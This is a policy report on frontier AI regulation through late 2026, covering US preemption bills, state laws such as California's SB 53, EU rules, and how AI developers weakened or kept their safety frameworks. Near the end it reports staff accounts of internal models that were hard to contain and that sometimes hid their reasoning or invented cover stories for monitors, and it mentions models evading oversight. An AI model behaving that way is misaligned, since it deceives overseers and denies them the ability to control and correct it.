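| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar duties, plus federal power to suspend a model in an emergency | Bars new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
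| FRONTIER Act, revised, November 2026 | Private verifiers and federal power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Stricter state laws stand, weaker ones give way |
| SAFE AI Act, draft, December 2026 | Government evaluators inside companies, government safety standards and liability for what models do to third parties | Stricter state laws stand |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Federal approval before release | Stricter state laws stand |

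Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 as a narrower successor to their June draft. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill would override state law only on subjects it regulates itself. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the preemption clause had no expiry date. The June draft would have overridden far more state laws, but only for three years. Congress has made temporary limits on state law permanent before, as it did with internet taxes and credit reporting, so it might have done the same with the June draft's preemption.

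No version has reached a vote of the full House. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that committees had approved eleven AI bills but House leaders had scheduled none of them.

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027, in the November 3 midterm elections. On November 19 Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act that calls for floor preemption. The same day Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, described the planned SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the change "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable".

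The elections made a broad ban on state AI laws much less likely but did not make a federal safety law certain. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, and Obernolte has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mixture of state laws to continue and considers a federal standard possible.

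### State rules

Senate Bill 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the main American law in force on frontier AI. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Center Forward (2026) summarises the duties as publishing risk assessments and safety disclosures, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

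A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before it releases a new model, it must publish a report on the model and its risks. It has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The California law largely lets each company decide what its framework says. It requires no outside audit and does not specify which tests a model must pass. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Suppose a company has promised to delay any model that gives substantial help with building a biological weapon. California can punish the company for breaking that promise while it is in force, but not for replacing it with a weaker one and explaining why.

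New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

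Illinois enacted a third law in mid-2026, modelled on the other two. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the subjects all three share.

KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the three laws could become a national standard in practice. The GW Regulatory Studies Center likewise expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. This seems plausible for published documents, because a safety framework posted for Californians is visible to everyone. Companies would be less likely to extend a costly duty nationwide if they could confine it to one state, as AT&T showed when it stopped selling home internet in New York.

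### European rules

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it trained the model. Since August 2025 such companies have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

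In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's safety chapter goes further than California's law. Signatories must set levels of risk in advance, and in most cases they must let independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the act but has to find its own way to prove that it does.

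The European penalties are also far larger. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe. It has had these powers for only a few months, so companies know little about how strictly it will use them.

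American preemption could not remove these duties, but they apply only to models that companies put on the European market. This leaves a safety gap, because a developer could use a powerful model inside its American offices for months before offering it to anyone. California's law covers part of this period by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use.

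Lawmakers in both places have made the safety framework their main tool. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should be required to write and publish one, even though governments have otherwise lost interest in regulating frontier AI.

### Federal licensing without a licensing law

The administration's attitude to frontier risk changed in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. Until then, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), administration officials had dismissed such risks for months and engaged with the issue mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws.

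In early June Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models before release and explicitly did not require licensing. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may make available to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing in practice.

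OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whom it identified to the government. On July 8 the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wider release. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes this as formalising government approval for the public release of frontier models.

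This informal pressure can keep a model off the market, which no state law in force allows. But developers have no published standard to meet. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. A company that does not know what officials will object to may test more widely, or it may decide that good relations with the administration matter more than extra tests. The public cannot tell which is happening, because neither the government nor the companies publish the full results of these reviews.

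The pressure could also end as quickly as it began, because this president or a new one could remove it without a vote, whereas a statute would stay in force until Congress repealed it. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September, has the same weakness.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have replaced this improvised system. The Commerce Department could have suspended a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and a final order would have expired after 90 days unless the department made a new finding. The developer could have demanded a hearing, with the burden of proof on the government. No other federal official could have restricted a frontier model on those grounds. The MONITOR Act, by contrast, would turn the informal approvals into a formal licensing system.

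### The arguments over preemption

Supporters of preemption note that a developer trains one model for the whole country. Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI also cross state lines. The White House adds that conflicting state rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. The trade group CCIA has made the industry's case for a single set of rules, although Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that technology companies lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut.

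In 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued for a "learning period" in which governments would hold off on new AI rules, modelled on the light regulation of the early internet. That history partly supports him, since new websites did not need legal advice in every state. It is less encouraging about voluntary safety practice, because the advertising networks let their privacy programme weaken once Congress lost interest.

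The complaint that state rules conflict is weak for frontier safety, because the three state laws closely resemble one another. It is stronger for AI law as a whole, which includes state rules on hiring, chatbots and training data.

Opponents make separate arguments about power and content. EPIC's argument about the power of the president and the FTC is strong, but it does not apply to an act of Congress. On content, EPIC called the White House framework "light on protection". Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the minimum protections states now provide into a federal maximum. He added that states had often acted on technology while Congress stalled. The Center for American Progress, which published Alvarez's paper against a moratorium, also warns against broad bans.

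Between these camps are those who would accept narrow preemption in exchange for a substantial federal rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing for Carnegie, based this position on other industries, where Congress usually replaced the state rules it removed. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but judged that its sweeping preemption made it worse than no bill. The draft would have regulated catastrophic risk but blocked state laws on any aspect of model development, removing more regulation than it added.

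This middle position leaves hard questions about wording. Under a federal floor, it can be unclear whether a state law is stricter than the federal one, because it may be stricter about audits and looser about deadlines. Judges may also read a narrow ban broadly, as they did with the airline statute. The July FRONTIER Act, for example, barred states from imposing "new" obligations, yet the summary from Trahan's office named existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of its targets.

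Companies' positions have shifted with the political prospects. When preemption looked achievable, OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation in return for relief. The July bill would have created a market for private verification of AI systems by requiring the largest developers to hire verifiers. Fathom, a group that promotes such verification, backed the bill. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued in statements collected by Capitol Releases that a market of accountable verifiers would work better than trying to write perfect rules and freeze them in place.

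### How wide the gap is

State AI laws still bind frontier developers, so preemption has not created a regulatory gap. But preemption remains threatened and contested, and those laws may not last. A company that takes California's law less seriously because Congress might override it runs a larger risk after the elections than it did in December 2025.

No American statute in force requires a frontier model to pass a safety test, limits the risk a developer may take, or requires developers to let outsiders check their work. Europe requires some of this for models sold there, and US federal officials can informally hold back a release, but developers otherwise decide these matters themselves.

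That gap predates the campaign for preemption. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and let the state sue those that did not. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that states then turned from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over that bill. This happened before Congress took up the moratorium. The federal campaign may still have discouraged some states from requiring more, and Hochul softened New York's bill in the same month as Trump's order. But industry had lobbied against the stricter version for months, and nobody can separate the two influences.

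The state laws also change what counts as voluntary. Before 2026, a large developer that published a safety framework was doing more than American law required. California now requires the document, so publishing one is weak evidence of the company's own commitment. The company still chooses what goes in the framework, such as which dangers it tests for, how severe a result would stop a release, whether outsiders can check the findings, and how often it revises those terms.

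## Have AI developers kept or weakened their own safety commitments since 2025?

Since the start of 2025, the leading AI developers have attached more conditions to their promises to hold back dangerous models. Some have also published fuller accounts of their models' risks and let outsiders criticise those accounts in public. This record can only show how companies behave while preemption of state AI law is a possibility.

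### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. These included testing models for dangers before release, with outside help, and protecting model weights, the files that hold a trained model. Nine more companies joined over the next year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, this time including xAI, went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risks below its own limits.

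*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the signatories on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, took the top six places with at least 60% each. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen companies got zero. A zero means that a company disclosed nothing, so it may still protect its weights well. The study attributes much of this uncertainty to vague wording and the lack of any mechanism for monitoring companies. The chemical industry's code had the same flaw in its first decade.

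In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules on AI, graded eight developers on safety and gave none of them higher than a C+. These grades don't measure change over time, which requires comparing successive versions of the companies' safety frameworks.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development.

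The April version also allowed OpenAI to lower those requirements. When it announced the change, OpenAI wrote that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions. The last condition is also weak in the case that matters most, when the rival has no safeguards, because almost any safeguard would then meet it.

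In the same revision, OpenAI also stopped requiring tests for the ability to spread disinformation and said it would consider them voluntarily, Fortune (2025) reported. It added Safeguards Reports, which describe its protections and how well they work. The Decoder noted that the revision followed reports that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it spent on safety reviews.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

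In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set a level of safeguards for each level of dangerous ability. The company promised "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". It made two relatively small cuts to the policy in 2025. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level of danger before building models at the current one, though it also added a new threshold for weapons development. In May, the same month it first put its third level of safeguards into effect, it decided that security at that level did not need to stop sophisticated insiders.

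Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated February 24, 2026, replaced the policy's central promise. The July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), describes the old policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This slightly overstates how strict the old policy was, because from late 2024 a footnote let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

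The promise to delay remains in an appendix about competitors, but it covers only "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong safety case, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until it can match them. Neither promise applies when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor that can't make a strong safety case. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to its executives at the time.

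Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- **Unclear tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that the risk was high.
- **Politics.** It cited "an anti-regulatory political climate" and slow government action.
- **Cost.** Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. A RAND report had called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

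It could have defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it would easily comply, Anthropic wrote, but that would have undermined the policy's purpose.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique by the blogger Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, confirmed that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but stressed that it had not lowered any safeguard already in place. In exchange, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, let outside experts review the report without most of the redactions. In April 2026 it also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its board, the power to demand such reviews and approve the reviewers.

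### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind revised its safety framework in February 2025 and warned that it might not adopt some of the measures unless other developers did something similar, reasoning that certain measures protect society only if everyone takes them. In September 2025 it broadened the framework to cover models that manipulate people or resist being shut down, and extended its safety reviews to some large internal uses.

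In its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe if the company could not reduce the danger. Under this definition of risk, the promise does not cover a Meta model if a rival already sells an equally dangerous one.

In the same month, xAI released a draft framework that applied only to future models, and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the final version in August.

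By early 2026, four of the five developers had, in different ways, made some of their promises depend on what others did. OpenAI, Google and Meta had done so before Congress considered a moratorium on state laws.

### The revisions beside the legal events

If companies promise less when they expect less regulation, they should have cut safety commitments mostly after events that made state law less likely, and added them mostly after events that made it more likely.

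| Date | Change to a safety framework | Latest legal event | State law at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google ties some measures to rivals' conduct, Meta publishes its first framework and xAI a draft | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, September 2024 | Threat reduced |
| March 31, 2025 | Anthropic adds a weapons threshold and drops its promise to define tests early | As above | Threat reduced |
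| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI adds its clause about rivals | As above | Threat reduced |
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from its security standard | A House committee takes up the moratorium, May 2025 | Threat reduced further |
| August 20, 2025 | xAI publishes its final framework | The Senate drops the moratorium, July 2025 | Threat restored |
| September 22, 2025 | Google covers more dangers and some internal uses | California's legislature passes SB 53, September 2025 | Law imminent |
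| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause and adds Risk Reports | Trump's order against state laws, December 2025, then SB 53 takes effect, January 2026 | In force but contested |
| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic narrows its threshold for automated research | Draft Great American AI Act, June 2026 | In force but contested |
| August 2026 | OpenAI begins rewriting its framework | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | In force but contested |

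The 2025 rows fit the theory, since companies loosened their terms in the spring, while the threat was low, and broadened them after the Senate vote. But other events explain the same dates. Companies that signed up in Seoul were due to publish their frameworks by the February 2025 Paris summit, and European duties for general-purpose models began that August, shortly before Google's expansion. Nine dates are also too few to establish a pattern.

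The largest cut, in Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, fits this pattern less easily because it came eight weeks after California's law took effect. Trump's order may have made the law look fragile, but Anthropic did not complain about state rules or their uncertain future. It counted SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code among the successes of its original policy. It complained instead that safety had not gained "meaningful traction at the federal level", which left rivals free to race ahead. No state law in force would have required those rivals to pause either. Preemption would matter here mainly by ruling out stricter state laws that could bind all developers at once.

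SB 53 may even have encouraged companies to keep ambitious promises out of their published frameworks, because California can punish a developer for breaking its framework. Anthropic now meets the legal requirements through a Frontier Compliance Framework that is separate from its voluntary policy. OpenAI likewise wrote a separate governance framework for California's law and the EU's AI Act. The companies can explain the separation as a matter of organization, since the laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways. But it also lets a company weaken its voluntary policy without changing the document that a state enforcer would probably rely on first.

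By October 2026 Anthropic had also shared with Congress a draft bill that would preempt significant parts of state law and replace them with federal rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would remove so much state law. Anthropic had supported SB 53 a year earlier, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to critics that the company had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. A company that wants a common rule can consistently back a state law first and a federal one later, but the draft would have relieved Anthropic of some of the state duties it had supported.

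### Competition, capability and money

In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported an executive's view that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", and noted that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Competition explains why so many of the revisions refer to rivals better than it explains their timing, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already competing hard in 2023, when Anthropic promised to pause.

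Growing capability explains the timing better. A promise to stop at a dangerous threshold is easy to make while the threshold is far away. Anthropic excluded insiders from its security standard the month it first applied, and wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". OpenAI began its rewrite as a model called Astra approached OpenAI's Critical rating. The safety measures had become more burdensome, so under the rule set out earlier for when a company adopts one, a company might drop them even if the threat of law had not changed.

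OpenAI, however, accepted a delay rather than retreat from its commitments when its model Astra approached a risk threshold. In August 2026 it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber abilities, paused some of its work and slowed the model down, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed the critical rating, its first, and said that the model needed stronger safeguards. It was still applying its April 2025 framework, although it could have invoked the clause about rivals or finished the rewrite first.

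Commercial pressure is hard to separate from competition, because a company that falls behind its rivals also loses customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October 2026 stock market filing as an argument that the company will fall behind unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. On his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will follow the rest of its plan for slowing frontier AI development only if the whole industry does.

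The evidence is mixed on whether commercial pressure leads companies to cut expensive safeguards first. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power. Amodei listed costly steps that Anthropic had taken within a year, including strict filters against biological misuse, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these steps were costly but thinks that circumstances forced some of them. Both companies have given up promises about hypothetical future models while paying for safeguards on their current ones.

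### Late reports and alleged breaches

A company can also ignore a commitment without rewriting it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report and published a short one weeks later. In August, sixty British legislators accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report about six weeks later.

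All three lapses happened before California's law took effect. A late report now risks a penalty and not just criticism.

SB 53 also allowed critics to accuse a developer of breaking the law when it departed from its own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyber ability, and the group argued that this rating required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI answered that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods, but conceded that the wording it had written was ambiguous.

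Anthropic has disclosed several lapses of its own. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists examples from the August 2026 report, including AI agents that worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run in which the company trained directly on misaligned behaviour. The new policy requires Anthropic to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it describes. A rival that publishes no such report may have had worse lapses, so the list is better evidence of Anthropic's openness than of its relative safety.

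### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment, begun in February 2026, of the risk from AI agents used inside companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, though no law required them to. METR also reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports several times, and each time it accepted the main conclusion but criticized the evidence.

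Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and crude to settle the matter, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because later tests, including its own, had shown that the model could not do the work.

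In October METR reviewed the part of the August report that covers misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low. But they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Limited abilities will stop being a reason for reassurance as models improve. The review was also light, based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

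For two reviews published on November 5, METR had much more access but less freedom to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, since a rival would learn from such data, but the redactions mean that readers must take the central finding largely on trust.

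METR cannot stop a release, and Anthropic can set the terms of METR's access. Even so, outsiders found a miscounted survey answer and said so publicly within months. Neither TRUSTe's privacy seals nor the chemical industry's code allowed this much criticism.

### Anthropic crosses its own line

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic would consider it met if it observed or expected progress at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI, and automation plausibly caused much of the increase. In its example, a year at the usual rate triples computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. A year at double speed brings two years' worth of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

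Anthropic adjusted the definition effective July 8, 2026, a week before the date that the August Risk Report covered. The new definition excludes a steady or slowing rate of progress, even if AI has made that progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. In the report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a gain of about 76 times, compared with 81 times for a factor of 2.

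The evidence did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had done so by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations thought it probably had not. In early November, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra is a METR researcher but was writing for herself, without access to the unredacted report.

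Anthropic's position changed within about two weeks in its filings for investors. On October 26 it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. In its description of Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic did not count that model as having met the threshold.

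Anthropic's 2025 policy listed required safeguards for dramatic acceleration of research, and the company promised not to train or deploy models without them. Under the 2026 policy, the same threshold calls for plans, such as recording all critical AI development work, researching stronger security and publishing reports that outsiders review. The promise to delay would apply only if Anthropic were clearly ahead, or if its competitors all had strong safety cases. The February rewrite had a practical effect within nine months, when Anthropic reached a threshold that might have obliged it to stop under the old policy, but continued. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

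The admission still went somewhat against Anthropic's interest in appearing routine, since the company was about to sell shares to the public. It told investors about a safety threshold that it could have interpreted more narrowly, and it applied a provision in its policy that lets a forecast trigger the threshold.

### What employees say

Two weeks after that filing, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026, Axios) reported that many staff at both companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who described models that were hard to contain in internal tests and sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Several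 feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

These sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But they see evidence that the public does not, because Anthropic redacts it and OpenAI does not publish it. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had recently delayed training a model while it improved security. Both companies described what they may do, in the conditional language of their revised frameworks.

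Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have debated whether to keep future models for internal use, where the fewest rules would apply to the most capable models. OpenAI's compliance framework covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model evades oversight. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety laws, says Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

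## Are AI developers converging on common safety standards, and who sets them?

The largest AI developers describe their safety work in similar terms. Each has a document that sets levels of danger, lists the protections for each level and explains who decides. They agree much less on how strict the protections should be, and most now tie some of their promises to what rivals do. A common standard would reduce developers' fear of losing ground to a less careful company. Legislators, who can create one by copying company policies into law, have made the most progress so far. Companies can also agree on a standard themselves, or the government can persuade them all to make the same promises.

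### From company policy to law

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more disclosure and outside checking, and SB 53 drew on it. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, it argued that the bill would write into law what it and several rivals already did, and would keep companies from cutting back on disclosure to compete. In Europe, independent experts drafted the code of practice with comments from more than a thousand participants, including the developers. Its safety chapter, like SB 53, centres on a framework that each company writes for itself.

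| Practice | Company policies, early 2025 | SB 53 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | Each company sets its own | Each company sets and publishes its own | Each company sets its own, but must cover weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation |
| Outside evaluation | Some companies, on their own terms | The company describes its approach | Compulsory for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
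| Stopping a model that is too dangerous | Most companies promise it, with exceptions | No such duty | The company may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable |
| Reporting serious incidents | Voluntary | To the state, usually within 15 days | To the EU's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days |
| Who sees the framework | The public | The public | The AI Office, with public summaries where needed |

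In some respects, California's law is stricter than the companies' own standards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an AI agent acting on its own attacked hospital computers and 200 patients died, the incident would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's. The law also forbids developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

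OpenAI stopped requiring tests for disinformation in April 2025. Three months later, the EU code brought the subject back by making harmful manipulation one of four risks that signatories must assess, and OpenAI signed it.

California's SB 53 requires a company to explain how it reviews the risks before releasing a model, but not to hold the model back. When the law passed, Anthropic's policy still contained its promise to pause, so the law required less than the most careful company had already offered. It required more than the least careful had done, since xAI had published its final framework only a month earlier. California's 2003 privacy law had a similar effect by requiring all websites to do what the leading ones already did.

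Europe kept a version of the promise to stop. Companies that signed the safety chapter may continue to develop or sell a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they set in advance. A company could set lenient criteria, but it has to defend them to a regulator that can impose fines.

The June 2026 federal draft, the Great American AI Act, largely copied California's law. According to Roll Call, large developers would have had to publish their thresholds and explain how they protect model weights, respond to incidents and manage risks from internal use, including models that evade oversight. The draft kept California's harm thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but raised the maximum fine to $1 million a day and added the independent audits that California had left out.

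If Congress preempted SB 53 without a replacement, a company could stop publishing its framework in the United States. It would still have to give one to European regulators for models it sells there, but those regulators are not required to ensure that the public gets the full text. The practice would continue in Europe, but American researchers and journalists would lose their best way to check it.

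SB 53 also gives industry bodies some influence over what the law means in practice, because developers must explain how they take account of national and international standards and industry best practice. A group of companies that defines best practice helps set the standard by which outsiders judge every framework.

### Agreement inside the industry

The Frontier Model Forum is the main candidate for setting common safety standards among AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It funds safety research and publishes guidance on testing for dangerous abilities, setting thresholds and working with outside assessors. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

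The forum has few members and they have similar problems, conditions that helped Europe's container designers reach an early agreement. But it does not inspect its members or publish grades of their conduct, so it is more like the early chemical industry code than the nuclear industry's inspection body. Preempting state law would not affect the forum directly, but it would remove one reason for companies to care about its guidance, since no state could ask whether they followed it.

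METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, compared the written safety policies of twelve companies in the March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found nine recurring elements, although not every policy contained all of them. The nine included danger thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting deployment or development, and rules for updating the policy.

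Safety policies can set thresholds for the same risk and still differ greatly in strictness. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A model could meet that threshold without meeting the one in Meta's first framework, which did not count dangers that a rival's model already posed.

The companies have also converged on adding clauses about rivals that let them avoid their promises. These clauses made practice more uniform but weakened the commitments, at least on paper.

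### A limit on how capable models may become

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a much more ambitious kind of agreement. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, on November 30, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued in a post that companies should limit how far AI exceeds human ability, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

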